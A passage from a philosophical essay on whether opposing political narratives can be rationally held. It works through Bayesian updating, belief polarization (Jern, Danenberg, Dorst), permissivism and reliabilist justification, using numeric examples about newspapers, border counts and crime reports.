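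The same definition makes it hard to use Levy's argument to defend Almagro's relatives. If the narrative they believe "in the abstract" is relevant to how they treat the family next door as well as to how they vote, Levy's definition implies that they don't really believe it, so his argument wouldn't show that they believe it rationally.

### How a believer can fail

Levy's detective is rational only as long as he follows the evidence he has. If he knows that the suspect was in prison on the night of the murder and arrests him anyway, the planted evidence does not make the arrest rational.

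Political beliefs can fail in the same way. Suppose Tomás reads the official count, accepts that it is accurate and shows a fall in crossings, and still believes that they rose. He believes this against evidence he accepts, so unless his standards of reasoning are very strange, his belief fails all three versions of subjective justification. If he instead dismisses the count as fake, his belief may still be subjectively justified, provided he has some reason for dismissing it other than disliking the result.

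Experience can also count against a belief. Sosa imagines a man who believes there is a black cube of coal in front of him when what he sees looks like a round white snowball. Even if the man cannot find out that his beliefs are unreliable, something is wrong from his own point of view. The same is true of a shopkeeper who believes that newcomers have driven away all his customers when he has never been busier.

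Lynch makes the more general accusation that climate denialists and fascists "believe certain false propositions without evidence". If Levy is right about testimony, it is too hasty to call them *subjectively* irrational on this ground, because a climate sceptic who has heard the same thing from several trusted people does have evidence of a kind. The charge fits better when someone makes up a claim, or repeats a rumour they wouldn't trust if it were about any other subject.

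Partisans can also undercut their own narratives. Lynch gives two examples, each an accusation that one side makes against the other. People on the right say that the left praises free inquiry while insisting on respectful language that restricts it. People on the left say that workers who support tariffs are often hurting the manufacturers they want to help.

Whether these are failures depends on what else the accused believe. A worker might want to save the car factory in his town, know that it runs on imported steel, and support a tariff on steel. He is not yet inconsistent, because he may think the tariff will bring in enough new business to make up for the higher price. But if he also accepts that the factory will lose more than it gains, then by his own beliefs the tariff works against what he wants. Similarly, a student can favour both respectful language and free inquiry if she thinks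 respectful language brings more people into a discussion. She has a problem only if she agrees that the rules she supports keep people from raising serious questions. An opponent who supplies the missing premise shows that the two positions conflict given the *opponent's* beliefs.

A person can fail Foley's standard in ways an outsider might not notice. According to the review in *Logical Analysis and History of Philosophy*, a belief can fail to survive a person's self-criticism because they don't hold it confidently enough or because it conflicts with their other beliefs. A voter who thinks newspapers should never rely on anonymous sources, but who believes an anonymously sourced story about the other party's leader, will find such a conflict if he looks for it.

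### Equal justification for opposite beliefs

None of this prevents two people from passing the test with opposite beliefs. Let P be the claim that burglaries in a certain town rose last year. The argument goes like this:

1. How far a person is subjectively justified in a belief depends only on their experiences, their evidence as they understand it, and their other beliefs.
2. Two people can differ in these respects.
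3. They can differ in such a way that what one person has to go on supports P exactly as strongly as what the other has to go on supports not-P.
4. So one person can be subjectively justified in believing P to the same degree as another is in believing not-P.

The first premise is Lynch's definition and the second is obvious. The third requires only one possible example. Suppose that the woman from the earlier example has read one local newspaper for thirty years and that it is still as accurate as ever. Her neighbour has read a rival paper for just as long and found it just as accurate. This week her paper reports that burglaries rose (P), and his reports that they did not. Neither has seen the other's paper. If each expects their own paper to be right nine times out of ten, she can have a credence of 0.9 in P while he has a credence of 0.9 in not-P. They do equally well on all three versions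 of the standard, because each has evidence of the same strength, understands it correctly and would stand by it on reflection.

Lynch understandably calls the conclusion uncontroversial, since it follows from a definition and an everyday example. Even philosophers who think a body of evidence supports only one attitude can accept it, because the two neighbours have different evidence. Philosophers who think subjective justification isn't worth much can accept it too. Almagro makes the stronger claim that two people with the *same* information can rationally disagree, which this argument doesn't show.

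It also shows very little about truth. One hundred pairs of neighbours like these, each pair divided over a different claim, would hold 200 beliefs, each with a credence of 0.9, and exactly 100 would be true. Each newspaper may well be right nine times out of ten overall, but whenever they contradict each other, one is wrong. If the narratives are incompatible but not exact opposites, both sides can be mistaken, so fewer than half of the beliefs may be true.

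Foley accepts this consequence. First Things' *Irrationality and Intellectual Flaws* quotes him as saying that even a brain in a vat "whose opinions are massively unreliable" can be rational in his sense. Spohn (2018), in *Epistemic justification*, argues that we still have to begin with what counts as a reason for a particular person and then look for more objective standards, with no guarantee of complete success. Spohn considers objective standards desirable, but thinks we can't take them for granted because of scepticism about induction, the doubt whether past experience gives us any reason to expect one thing over another.

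Alston (1989) thinks rationality in Foley's sense is of minor interest, because our main aim in judging beliefs is to have true ones and avoid false ones. An employer choosing an executive wants to know whether the candidates usually form their beliefs on good grounds. It doesn't help much to learn that each would, on reflection, approve of their own grounds. Someone deciding which of the two neighbours to believe about the burglaries is in a similar position. Learning that both are equally justified from their own points of view gives her no reason to believe one over the other.

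## How the same evidence can support opposite beliefs

The neighbours who disagreed about burglaries had read different newspapers, but two people can also reasonably move in opposite directions after reading the same report. How far a report should move someone depends on what else they believe, especially on how likely they think the report would have been to appear if it were false.

### Bayes' rule

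The standard account of how credences should change is Bayes' rule, which gives a person's new credence in a claim after they learn some evidence:

new credence = (old credence × probability of the evidence if the claim is true) ÷ overall probability of the evidence

To get the overall probability, take the product in brackets and add the matching product for the case where the claim is false.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a credence of 0.5 that a new fence has reduced illegal crossings at their border. A news outlet then reports that it has. Ana considers the outlet decent but careless. She thinks it would run this report with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.3 if it were false. Ben considers the outlet a government mouthpiece that runs success stories mostly when there is a failure to cover up, so he puts these probabilities at 0.4 and 0.6.

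Ana: (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.73

Ben: (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.40

Both apply the rule correctly and are coherent. But distrust alone would not have lowered Ben's credence. If he thought the outlet had a 0.6 probability of running such a story whether or not it was true, he would have stayed at 0.5. His credence falls only if he thinks the outlet is more likely to run the story when it is false than when it is true.

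Ben's figures needn't come from prejudice. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, model people who follow Bayes' rule but aren't sure that a source is as accurate as it is supposed to be. Suppose the outlet advertises a record that matches Ana's figures, and Ben thinks there is an even chance that this record is genuine. If it isn't, he thinks the outlet would run the story with a probability of 0 if the story were true and 0.9 if it were false. Averaging the two possibilities gives his 0.4 and 0.6. In this model, a message can also change how far people trust its source. For example, an email in which a colleague asks for money is so improbable that the reader suspects a scam.

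Still, Ana and Ben disagree about a matter of fact, and at most one of them is right about the outlet's record. Given 100 true claims and 100 false ones of this kind, Ana expects the outlet to report 80 of the true ones and 30 of the false ones, while Ben expects it to report 40 and 60. Someone could check by counting the claims the outlet reported, and if the real figures are 50 and 50, both of them are wrong. Ana and Ben can be coherent and still be wrong about the record, because Bayes' rule takes these probabilities as given.

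### Divergence from shared data

Belief polarization, as distinct from affective polarization, occurs when two people with opposing beliefs both become more confident after seeing the same data. Many psychologists have treated it as plainly irrational, but *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that correct reasoning can produce it. In one of the paper's examples, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is ahead. One concludes that Smith is the stronger player and the other that Jones is, because they disagree about who is playing white.

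Ana and Ben, too, disagree about what the evidence indicates. To see whether people could diverge without that kind of disagreement, Jern and colleagues used a stricter condition. They required both people to agree on which factors affect which, and on how probable the data are under every combination of those factors. The two could differ only in their initial credences about the underlying factors. If the data depend only on the disputed hypothesis, two such people can never move in opposite directions, because they use the same probabilities in Bayes' rule for the data if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. They can move in opposite directions when another factor also affects the data.

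Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty both grew more confident after reading two conflicting studies on whether it deters crime. Suppose everyone agrees that a study has a 0.9 chance of getting the right answer if the expert consensus is right, but that if the consensus is wrong, researchers' bias makes either result equally likely. The chance that the first study finds deterrence and the second finds none is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the consensus is right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if it is wrong, so conflicting studies are a sign that the consensus is wrong.

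Suppose a supporter has a credence of 0.8 that the death penalty deters crime, and the same credence that most experts think it doesn't. For her, the experts being wrong mostly means that it does. By Bayes' rule, her credence rises from 0.8 to 0.88. An opponent with mirror-image beliefs falls from 0.2 to 0.12. If they had read only the study that found no deterrence, both credences would have fallen, hers to 0.67 and his to 0.07.

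Jern and colleagues don't claim that the participants reasoned like this, only that the experiment can't rule it out. The explanation also requires people on each side to believe that the experts disagree with them, and the two sides can't both be right about that. Jern and colleagues ran simulations with randomly chosen probabilities to find out whether such cases are rare. In the three kinds of network where divergence is possible, it occurred in 5 to 12 percent of trials.

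People follow this pattern only loosely. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated an experiment from the 2014 paper with 314 American adults. The participants judged which of two types of disease a patient had, knowing how common each was and seeing two conflicting results from a test that is right 70 percent of the time. In one condition, ideal reasoners who began at 0.65 and 0.35 would have moved apart to 0.83 and 0.17. About 45 percent of participants in this condition became more confident in the type they had favoured, against 31 percent in a comparison group whose test results should not have changed their confidence. But the average change in confidence was about the same in both groups, so people polarized less than ideal reasoners would have. In a second experiment, attaching a tax increase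 to one of the answers did not significantly change how people revised their beliefs.

Political beliefs depend on many background assumptions. *Change My View?* (2026) describes models by Freeborn in which people hold a network of beliefs, including an ideology and views about which sources to trust. In these models, rational agents who see the same data can split into camps, and further evidence can deepen the split.

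### Learning that two issues go together

In the examples so far, people diverge on one question because they disagree about another, such as what the experts think. The economist Tuval Danenberg (2026) shows in *Bayesian Polarization* that people can also diverge on every question at once, even if they agree completely about what the evidence means.

His example has two issues, economic policy and immigration policy. The best policy on each is either liberal or conservative, which makes four possibilities. Two agents, L and H, start with different credences in these possibilities and then learn only that the best policies are either both liberal or both conservative, with no indication of which.

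| Best policies | L before | L after | H before | H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal on both | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Liberal on the economy, conservative on immigration | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Conservative on the economy, liberal on immigration | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Conservative on both | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

Before learning this, L's credence that the liberal economic policy is best was 3/8 + 1/4 = 5/8. The new information rules out the two mixed possibilities, and L's earlier credences in the remaining two add up to 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. L's new credence is therefore 3/8 ÷ 1/2 = 3/4. By the same steps, H's credence falls from 3/8 to 1/4. Because the numbers are symmetrical, their credences about immigration change in the same way.

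L moves toward the liberal view on the economy because the evidence rules out the mixed cases, in which L was evenly split on that issue. In the cases that remain, L thought it three times as likely that both policies should be liberal as that both should be conservative. If the two had learned instead that the best policies were opposed, only the mixed cases would have remained, and each would have assigned a probability of 1/2 to the liberal policy being best on each issue.

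More evidence of the same kind would never make L's and H's beliefs converge, because it doesn't distinguish "liberal on both" from "conservative on both". Danenberg proves that, with two issues and two options each, learning that the issues go together is the only kind of public information that can produce lasting divergence on both.

He also proves that there are limits. An earlier result, by Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2013), concerns a single scale, such as the best tax rate, with a finite number of options. If two people agree on how likely a piece of evidence is under each option, it can't push the whole of one person's distribution of credence lower and the whole of the other's higher. Danenberg extends this to any number of issues, as long as one counts combinations of issues as well as each issue separately. The example shows what goes wrong:

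| Claim | L | H |
|---|---|---|
| The conservative economic policy is best | 3/8 → 1/4 | 5/8 → 3/4 |
| The conservative policy is best on both issues | 1/8 → 1/4 | 3/8 → 3/4 |
| The conservative policy is best on at least one issue | 5/8 → 1/4 | 7/8 → 3/4 |

L and H diverge on the economy, but both become more confident that the conservative policy is best on both issues and less confident that it is best on at least one. Danenberg proves that no single piece of public evidence can make two Bayesians diverge on all such claims. They can diverge temporarily, but not permanently, on all claims that put the best policy above some level on every issue named. As the same kind of evidence accumulates, each possibility is either ruled out for everyone or becomes more likely for everyone. Survey questions usually cover one issue at a time, so surveys would record L and H as polarized.

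It is less clear how often anyone learns what L and H learned. Danenberg suggests that people may come to see mixed positions, such as Marxist economics with strict social traditionalism, as inconsistent. But people often learn only which views others tend to hold together, which is a fact about parties and their voters. That fact would support L's shift only if it were also evidence that the *correct* answers go together.

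### Expecting one's own opinion to shift

L could not have expected this shift in advance. Learning that the policies go together would raise L's credence in the liberal economic policy to 3/4, and learning that they are opposed would lower it to 1/2. L initially gave each possibility a 1/2 chance, so the average is 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8, which equals L's initial credence.

The same is true of Ana. She thought there was a 0.55 chance that the outlet would run the report and a 0.45 chance that it wouldn't. If it hadn't, her credence would have fallen to 0.22:

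0.55 × 0.73 + 0.45 × 0.22 ≈ 0.5

Philosophers call this requirement Reflection. A person's present credence must equal the average of the credences they might rationally have later, weighted by how likely they think each one is, because anyone who expects the evidence to make them more confident already has a reason to be more confident. Ana can still think her credence will probably rise a little, as long as she also sees a smaller chance that it will fall a lot.

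Real people seem to break this rule all the time. In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst describes having two books on his shelf, one by Steven Pinker and one by Thomas Piketty. He could predict that reading Pinker's would make him more optimistic about the economic system and that reading Piketty's would make him less so. People can often make similar predictions about how a university or a home town will change their politics. In a shorter essay, *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst imagines Nathan, who is undecided about both abortion and guns and sees no connection between them. Nathan knows that nearly everyone who gets into politics ends up with both of the Republican views or both of the Democratic ones. He can therefore expect that getting into politics will make him more confident that the two Republican views are either both right or both wrong,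 though he has no reason to think so now.

Models like those of Jern and colleagues don't explain how people can predict their own polarization. An outsider who knows what evidence is coming can predict which way two Bayesians' beliefs will move, but the Bayesians can't expect their own beliefs to move in a particular direction. Dorst concludes that either predictable polarization is irrational or the standard Bayesian account is incomplete.

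### Ambiguous evidence

Dorst thinks the standard picture leaves out ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence that makes it reasonable to be unsure what it is reasonable to think. His main example is a word puzzle. Haley has seven seconds to look at some letters and blanks and decide whether any English word fits. P-A-ET has a solution (*planet*), but P-G-ER doesn't. She gets a puzzle with a solution if a fair coin lands heads, and one without if it lands tails. Her credence that a word fits is therefore the same as her credence in heads, which starts at 0.5. Suppose she finds a word in half the puzzles that have one.

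| What happens | Probability | Rational credence in heads, standard account | Rational credence in heads, Dorst's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12 ≈ 0.58 |

On the standard account, when Haley finds no word, she learns only that she didn't find one. That happens three quarters of the time, and in a third of those cases there is a word, so her credence that there is one should be 1/3. Dorst thinks she also has evidence from how the letters look, because letters that form a word tend to look as though they might. She should respond to this evidence even though she can't tell for certain whether they look that way. So she should be unsure whether 1/3 or 2/3 is the reasonable credence when she finds nothing, but she has no such doubt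 when she finds a word.

This asymmetry violates Reflection, since Haley can expect her credence in heads to rise from 0.5 to 0.58 on average. Looking at the puzzle is still a good idea because it lowers her average error. Measured by the squared distance between her credence and the truth, that error is 0.25 if she stays at 0.5, 0.17 on the standard account, and 0.08 on Dorst's. Dorst holds that an update can be rational if a person can expect it to make their beliefs at least as accurate and their decisions at least as good as before.

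If Haley does this with many coins, her average credence in heads settles at about 0.58. She started out undecided about whether more than half the coins landed heads, but she becomes confident that they did. Thomas, who gets a solvable puzzle when the coin lands tails, becomes confident that more than half landed tails. In Dorst's view, a student at a liberal university may in the same way become better at spotting evidence that guns make people less safe, while an old friend in a conservative town becomes better at spotting evidence that guns make people safer. Neither has become worse at judging evidence, but over hundreds of news stories their beliefs about guns move far apart.

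Dorst tested part of this in an experiment. Some participants were in Haley's position and others in Thomas's, and each saw evidence about four coin flips. For half of each group, the evidence was word puzzles. The rest saw marbles drawn from one of two urns, one with a black marble and a red marble, and the other with two red marbles. A black marble proves which urn it came from, while a red one is only weak evidence for the urn with two reds. But people can use simple arithmetic to work out how much a red marble should change their beliefs. Dorst included the urns to check whether people were drifting apart only because they react too little to weak evidence.

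With the word puzzles, the average final credence in heads was 57.7 percent for people in Haley's position and 36.3 percent for people in Thomas's. The gap was significantly smaller with the urns; the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two gaps ran from 7 to 23 points. This is good evidence that word puzzles push people apart, but not that their final credences were reasonable, because an ordinary mistake could have the same effect. If people found half the words but stayed at 50 percent whenever they found nothing, instead of dropping to 33, their average would be 62.5. The urns test how people react to weak evidence in general, but people might make this mistake only when searching for something. Dorst also grants that the experiment doesn't establish that participants could have predicted their own shift.

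An essay on the web forum LessWrong, *Contra Kevin Dorst’s Rational Polarization*, objects that the ambiguity disappears once we say exactly what Haley observes. Whether or not she notices that the letters look promising, she can have a credence beforehand about how often promising letters form a word, and if she then follows Bayes' rule, Reflection holds. The essay accepts that real people can't keep track of so many credences and that their opinions may drift predictably as a result, but it considers this drift a failure of rationality.

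Dorst replies that this assumes people can always be certain of what they have observed. He thinks they can respond to a clue without being sure they have seen it, much as someone can be humble without knowing it. His model depends on this possibility. In the table, a credence of 2/3 is reasonable only when there is a word, so if Haley knew that 2/3 was the reasonable credence, she could conclude that there was a word. Dorst thinks she may know that her credence is 2/3 and still doubt that it should be.

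A reader's comment below the essay argues that someone could be sure of a profit by betting with Haley, but the profit isn't guaranteed. In the comment's scheme, the buyer pays Haley her present price of 50 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads. He also pays her now for a bet on tails that she will hand over after the puzzle, at the 42 cents she expects it to be worth to her by then. He would have spent 92 cents on a certain dollar. But Haley has no reason to accept 42 cents, because she now values a bet on tails at 50. If the buyer instead has to pay whatever she thinks the bet is worth after the puzzle, he loses when the coin lands tails, because she will want 67 cents and he will have paid $1.17 for a dollar. He would still make about 8 cents per coin on average.

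Over many coins, that average becomes nearly certain, and this is where Dorst's case is weakest. He proves that if Haley fully trusted each of her future opinions more than the one before, she couldn't predict that she would become confident of something she now doubts. To get predictable polarization, he relaxes this condition, requiring only that each step improve her accuracy about the questions she cares about, and he lets her forget the letters after every puzzle. He says forgetting is often harmless, as when we forget what we ate last Tuesday. He also thinks she can't undo the drift by recalling that she predicted it, because she can't tell which of her credences are too high.

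If a puzzle solver has found 25 words in 100 puzzles, and knows that she finds half the words there are, she can estimate that about 50 puzzles had a solution. This estimate ignores every hint she picked up from the letters, but it is still closer to the true total than her own confident opinion. Someone who has followed gun politics for years has no comparable record of how much evidence they tend to miss, so drift in their beliefs is harder to correct, though the resulting confidence is no more accurate.

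### Uniqueness and permissivism

Bayes' rule specifies how to change a credence but not where to start. If more than one starting point is reasonable, two people could have the same evidence, make no mistakes, and still disagree. Uniqueness is the view that this can't happen. *Do Great Minds Really Think Alike?* (Willard-Kyle, 2016) defines it as the claim that for any complete set of evidence and any proposition, there is just one attitude a person may rationally take. Permissivists think there is sometimes more than one. A moderate permissivist might say that the evidence allows one person to believe a claim and another to suspend judgment. An extreme permissivist thinks it can allow one person to believe the claim and another to believe its opposite. Willard-Kyle defends the extreme view.

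Much of the appeal of permissivism comes from ordinary disagreements. Walker (2022), in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, quotes Gideon Rosen's much-cited observation that juries divide over difficult cases, and palaeontologists over what killed the dinosaurs, without anyone being unreasonable. Permissivists often explain this by saying that people have different epistemic standards, or ways of getting from evidence to belief. Willard-Kyle argues that two people may, for instance, give different weight to the virtues of a theory. One resident might favour a simple, single-cause explanation of a rise in crime, while another prefers a complicated one that fits more of the details.

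Walker describes an argument that such standards can be equally good. If two standards agree in 98 percent of cases, are both right whenever they agree, and are each right in half of the remaining cases, then each is right 99 percent of the time, and a person could reasonably rely on either. But permissivism is less useful in an actual dispute, because each standard is right only half the time when the two conflict. A person who knows they are in such a case can no longer count on 99 percent accuracy. Walker thinks permissivism explains less about philosophical disagreement than its supporters hope, and also stresses that many disputes have three or more sides. If three camps hold mutually exclusive explanations of inflation, at least two camps are wrong, however well everyone has reasoned.

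Ana and Ben can still disagree after studying the same evidence, though more of it would bring them closer. Suppose their opinions of the outlet are only starting assumptions, each worth as much as having watched it deal with ten true claims and ten false ones. They then study its real record together and find that it reported six of ten true claims and five of ten false ones. Adding these to her imagined cases, Ana now estimates that it reports 14 out of 20 true claims and 8 out of 20 false ones. Ben's figures are 10 and 11. If both start again from a 0.5 probability that a claim is true, a new report of the same kind would move Ana to 0.64 and Ben to 0.48, still on opposite sides of 0.5. If they had studied a thousand claims of each kind, with 600 true ones and 500 false ones reported, the new report would move Ana to 0.55 and Ben to 0.54.

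A permissivist can plausibly call both of them rational after ten cases of each kind. After a thousand, anyone who stayed at Ben's original figures would need a good excuse. But as Danenberg's example shows, a large amount of evidence brings people's beliefs closer together only if it bears on the point they disagree about.

### Having the same information

Almagro claims that two people with exactly the same information can rationally disagree. Lynch grants that this can happen, either because people weigh the evidence differently or because they accept different basic principles about what counts as good evidence. Whether the claim is controversial depends on what "information" includes.

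If "information" covers only the report about the fence, Almagro's claim is true. Ana and Ben, for example, can differ because one of them has caught the outlet lying and the other hasn't. Defenders of uniqueness can accept this. As Willard-Kyle notes, the effect of any one piece of evidence depends on the rest, which is why uniqueness is about a person's *total* evidence. If "information" covers everything the two have ever seen or heard, Almagro's claim amounts to permissivism, and he would need to argue that different starting points can be equally reasonable, not just equally coherent.

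Outside thought experiments, two people almost never have the same total evidence. Jurors hear the same witnesses, but one may know from working in an emergency room what a fall does to a wrist, and another may once have been falsely accused. So Rosen's divided jury doesn't show that permissivism is true, because uniqueness could also allow these jurors to disagree. People may easily overlook such differences. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that Danenberg cites, 67 percent of Americans said partisans disagree over basic facts mainly because they interpret the same information differently. Many of those interpretations probably depend on things that only one side has seen or heard.

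Almagro doesn't need permissivism to argue that he and his relatives could both be rational, since their years apart had given them very different evidence. He would need it only if they had pooled everything they knew and still disagreed.

Haley and Thomas could narrow their disagreement about the coins by telling each other which words they had found, but Dorst points out that this takes patience and a good memory. A person's view of immigration may rest on twenty years of conversations, news stories and encounters, most of which they can no longer describe. Even if relatives at a family dinner honestly gave all the reasons they could remember, they would be sharing only a small part of the evidence that had shaped their views.

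## Being justified by reliable methods

Relatives who can't reconstruct twenty years of conversations and news stories can still ask how often their sources were right. This question concerns objective justification, which depends on how reliable a person's methods are.

### Reliability

In its simplest form, the reliability of a method is a proportion:

reliability = true beliefs the method produces ÷ all beliefs the method produces

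A method that produces 100 beliefs, 90 of them true, has a reliability of 0.9. Goldman made reliability the basis of a theory of justification in 1979. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the reliability required for justification is vague, but it should be well above 0.5 and needn't be 1. Perception, memory and good reasoning are usually reliable enough, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization usually are not.

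Counting only actual cases would make the test too easy. A pundit who makes just one election forecast, by tossing a coin, has a perfect record if it turns out right. Mattey explains that Goldman therefore also counts "close" cases, roughly those that could easily have happened. The coin could easily have landed the other way, so in a race between two candidates the pundit's method scores about 0.5.

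A person's surroundings matter for the same reason. Goldman imagines Henry, who drives past a barn and tells his son that it is a barn. He is right, but the area is full of fake barns that look real from the road, so Goldman denies that Henry *knows* he is looking at a barn. A voter is in a similar position if she happens to open the one genuine local news site among a dozen imitations. Everything she reads there may be true, but where she lives, trusting whatever looks like local news is not a reliable method.

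Reliability also depends on what goes into a method. A man who calculates crime rates from invented arrest figures will get the rates wrong however good his arithmetic is, so Goldman requires the beliefs a person reasons from to be justified too. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg extends this to testimony. On his view, if an informant formed a belief badly, people who take the informant's word lack justification as well, even if they listened carefully. Tomás's five sources all repeated one press office's inventions, so his belief about border crossings is unjustified on this view, even if he handles what he hears as sensibly as anyone.

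More demanding methods can be more reliable. Goldman compares someone who adds up a column of numbers once with someone who adds it up in two ways and believes the answer only if the results match. The same precaution works with news. Suppose a reader has two independent outlets that each get 90 percent of yes-or-no questions right. They will both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent. If she believes only what they agree on, about 99 percent of her beliefs will be true, though she'll have no opinion on the 18 percent of questions on which they disagree.

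### Good methods and false narratives

A reliable method still produces some false beliefs, so a narrative with many core claims may well contain a false one even if its narrator formed every belief in it by a reliable method. Unreliable methods also produce some true narratives. Suppose a man believes every corruption charge against a party he dislikes, and only one charge in five is true. His method has a reliability of 0.2, and it is a bad method even when the charge he believes is true.

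A single success is weak evidence of a good method, so a partisan needs more than one event to show that his side was right. Suppose we think a commentator is equally likely to be someone who gets 90 percent of yes-or-no questions right or someone who just guesses. One correct answer makes the odds 1.8 to 1 that the commentator is the accurate one (0.9 ÷ 0.5). Ten correct answers out of ten make them about 357 to 1.

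He also needs a way to check the method that doesn't depend on it. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagines Roxanne, who looks at her fuel gauge, believes the tank is as full as the gauge shows, and concludes that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she decides the gauge is reliable. But checking this way could never have revealed an error. A reader does the same if he judges his newspaper accurate on crime when everything he knows about crime comes from it.

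Even by this objective standard, two people can both be justified in believing opposite things. The neighbours whose newspapers disagreed about burglaries are an example, provided both papers really are right nine times out of ten. If the papers make their mistakes independently, they will contradict each other on 18 percent of yes-or-no questions.

But two reliable sources can contradict each other only so often. Whenever they do, at least one is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the share of questions on which they disagree. Two sources that are each right at least 80 percent of the time can contradict each other on at most 40 percent of questions. If two partisan channels disagree on 70 percent of questions and one is right 90 percent of the time, the other is right at most 40 percent of the time. There is no such limit on how often two people can be subjectively justified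 in believing contradictory claims.

### Strong justification

Reliability alone may not be enough for justification. Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. One day he finds himself believing that the president is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thinks the belief is unjustified, since Norman has no reason to trust it.

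Goldman's account of strong justification asks for more than a good success rate. As Mattey sets it out, it has three parts:

- The method is reliable.
- The believer acquired the method in a way that is itself reliable, or that tends to produce reliable methods.
- Nothing in the believer's mind undermines the method. They don't think it is unreliable, and they aren't justified in thinking so.

Suppose three people believe that illegal border crossings fell last year, and all three rely on the official yearly count, which is very accurate. Irene learned to use the count on a statistics course, where she saw how the office checks its figures. Pablo chose it because the office's logo is in his party's colours. Rosa took the same course as Irene but has since read a detailed, convincing but mistaken report that the office falsifies its figures. She has no answer to the report but keeps using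 the count out of habit. Only Irene is strongly justified, because Pablo could just as easily have picked a bad source and Rosa has good reason to distrust hers.

The requirement about how a person acquired a method also helps answer an objection from Roderick Chisholm. Someone might read tea leaves only once, at 2:17 on a Friday, to find out the number of planets, and get it right. The method "reading tea leaves at 2:17 on a Friday" would then have a perfect record. Goldman replies that nobody has such a detailed method in mind, and that a person who did could not have acquired it in a suitable way.

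Rosa's case shows how strong justification differs from objective justification as Lynch defines it. Her belief has objective justification because a reliable method supports it, whatever she thinks of that method. It lacks strong justification because of what else is in her mind. So a convincing smear campaign against an honest statistics office can deprive people of strong justification for believing its figures without making the figures less accurate.

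By either standard, a belief must be based on the reliable method to be justified by it. A man might believe out of loyalty that crossings fell, and later learn of the official count. He is then in the same position as Ana with her burglary figures, unless the count becomes part of why he still believes it.

### The generality problem

To calculate how often a method succeeds, we have to decide what the method is, and we can describe any way of forming a belief more broadly or more narrowly. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee, who defend evidentialism, have pressed this objection to reliabilism, called the generality problem. In their example, a man named Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree near his house. We can correctly describe his method as perception, as vision, or as vision of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, and each may have a different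 success rate.

Suppose Carmen reads in her usual outlet that muggings in her city have doubled. The report cites police figures. Someone has checked a large number of news reports, with these results:

| Description of Carmen's method | Reports checked | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the news | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Reading this outlet | 200 | 176 | 88% |
| Reading this outlet on crime | 40 | 22 | 55% |
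| Reading this outlet on crime when it cites police figures | 10 | 9 | 90% |

All four descriptions are true of what Carmen did. If a method must succeed at least 75 percent of the time to be reliable, hers is reliable under three of them and unreliable under the other. The narrowest description would be "reading this particular report", which has a success rate of either 100 percent or zero, so under that description reliability would be the same as truth.

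Some philosophers look to psychology for the right description of a method. Smith's method shouldn't be called "looking at a tree while wearing green socks", because the socks did not affect his belief. James Beebe proposes starting with a broad type of information processing and dividing it until no further division would make a difference to the success rate. On this approach, we should divide the reports from Carmen's sources by topic and by whether they cite police figures, but not by day of the week unless the outlet is worse on some days than on others. That gives the 90 percent figure, though ten reports are a small sample. Critics of Beebe reply that his procedure either fails to pick out a single method or keeps dividing until a belief counts as reliably formed whenever it is true and unreliably formed whenever it is false.

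Psychological descriptions also leave out much of what matters in politics. Carmen's mind may work the same way whether she is reading about muggings or football, and whether or not her outlet is honest. The outlet's record matters only if, like Goldberg, we count the informant's methods as well as the reader's.

Another reply relies on common sense. In experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues, people asked to name an object nearly always chose a word of middling generality, such as "dog" instead of "animal" or "labrador". In one study, at least 530 of 540 answers agreed. Erik Olsson suggests that people describe ways of forming beliefs with similar consistency, and Martin Jönsson found some evidence for this. He showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions, and they largely agreed on which verb described how each character did so. The more reliable they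 thought a character's method was, the more justified they tended to think the belief was. This agreement may not extend to politics, where Carmen's friends might say that she read about the muggings in the news and her opponents might say that she fell for propaganda.

Juan Comesaña replies that evidentialists face much the same problem, because they have to explain what it is for a belief to be *based on* evidence. Goldman points out that we judge the reliability of many things without describing them exactly. Someone who watches Geraldine sink more than 80 percent of her basketball shots can tell that her technique is reliable without knowing how she grips the ball or chooses an angle.

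Goldman's point is the most useful for judging narratives. We often don't need the one correct description of a method, as long as we compare methods under descriptions relevant to the disputed claim. A friend who defends Carmen's belief by citing the outlet's 88 percent relies mostly on its record on other subjects, where it was right 154 times out of 160. An opponent who cites the 55 percent ignores the police figures. Both percentages are accurate, but a description that includes the police figures tells us more about this report, because citing them makes a report more likely to be right.

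A source's measured reliability depends on the period considered as well as the subject. The newspaper whose new owner invents crime stories has an excellent record over thirty years but a terrible one since last spring. The recent record is the better guide to a report that appeared this week.

These comparisons don't give a single reliability score for "the left's sources", "the right's sources", or everything Almagro's relatives heard in Ceuta. The same broadcaster may be very reliable on border counts and very unreliable on crime, and a narrative about immigration may depend on its reports about both.

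### Evidence and accuracy as standards

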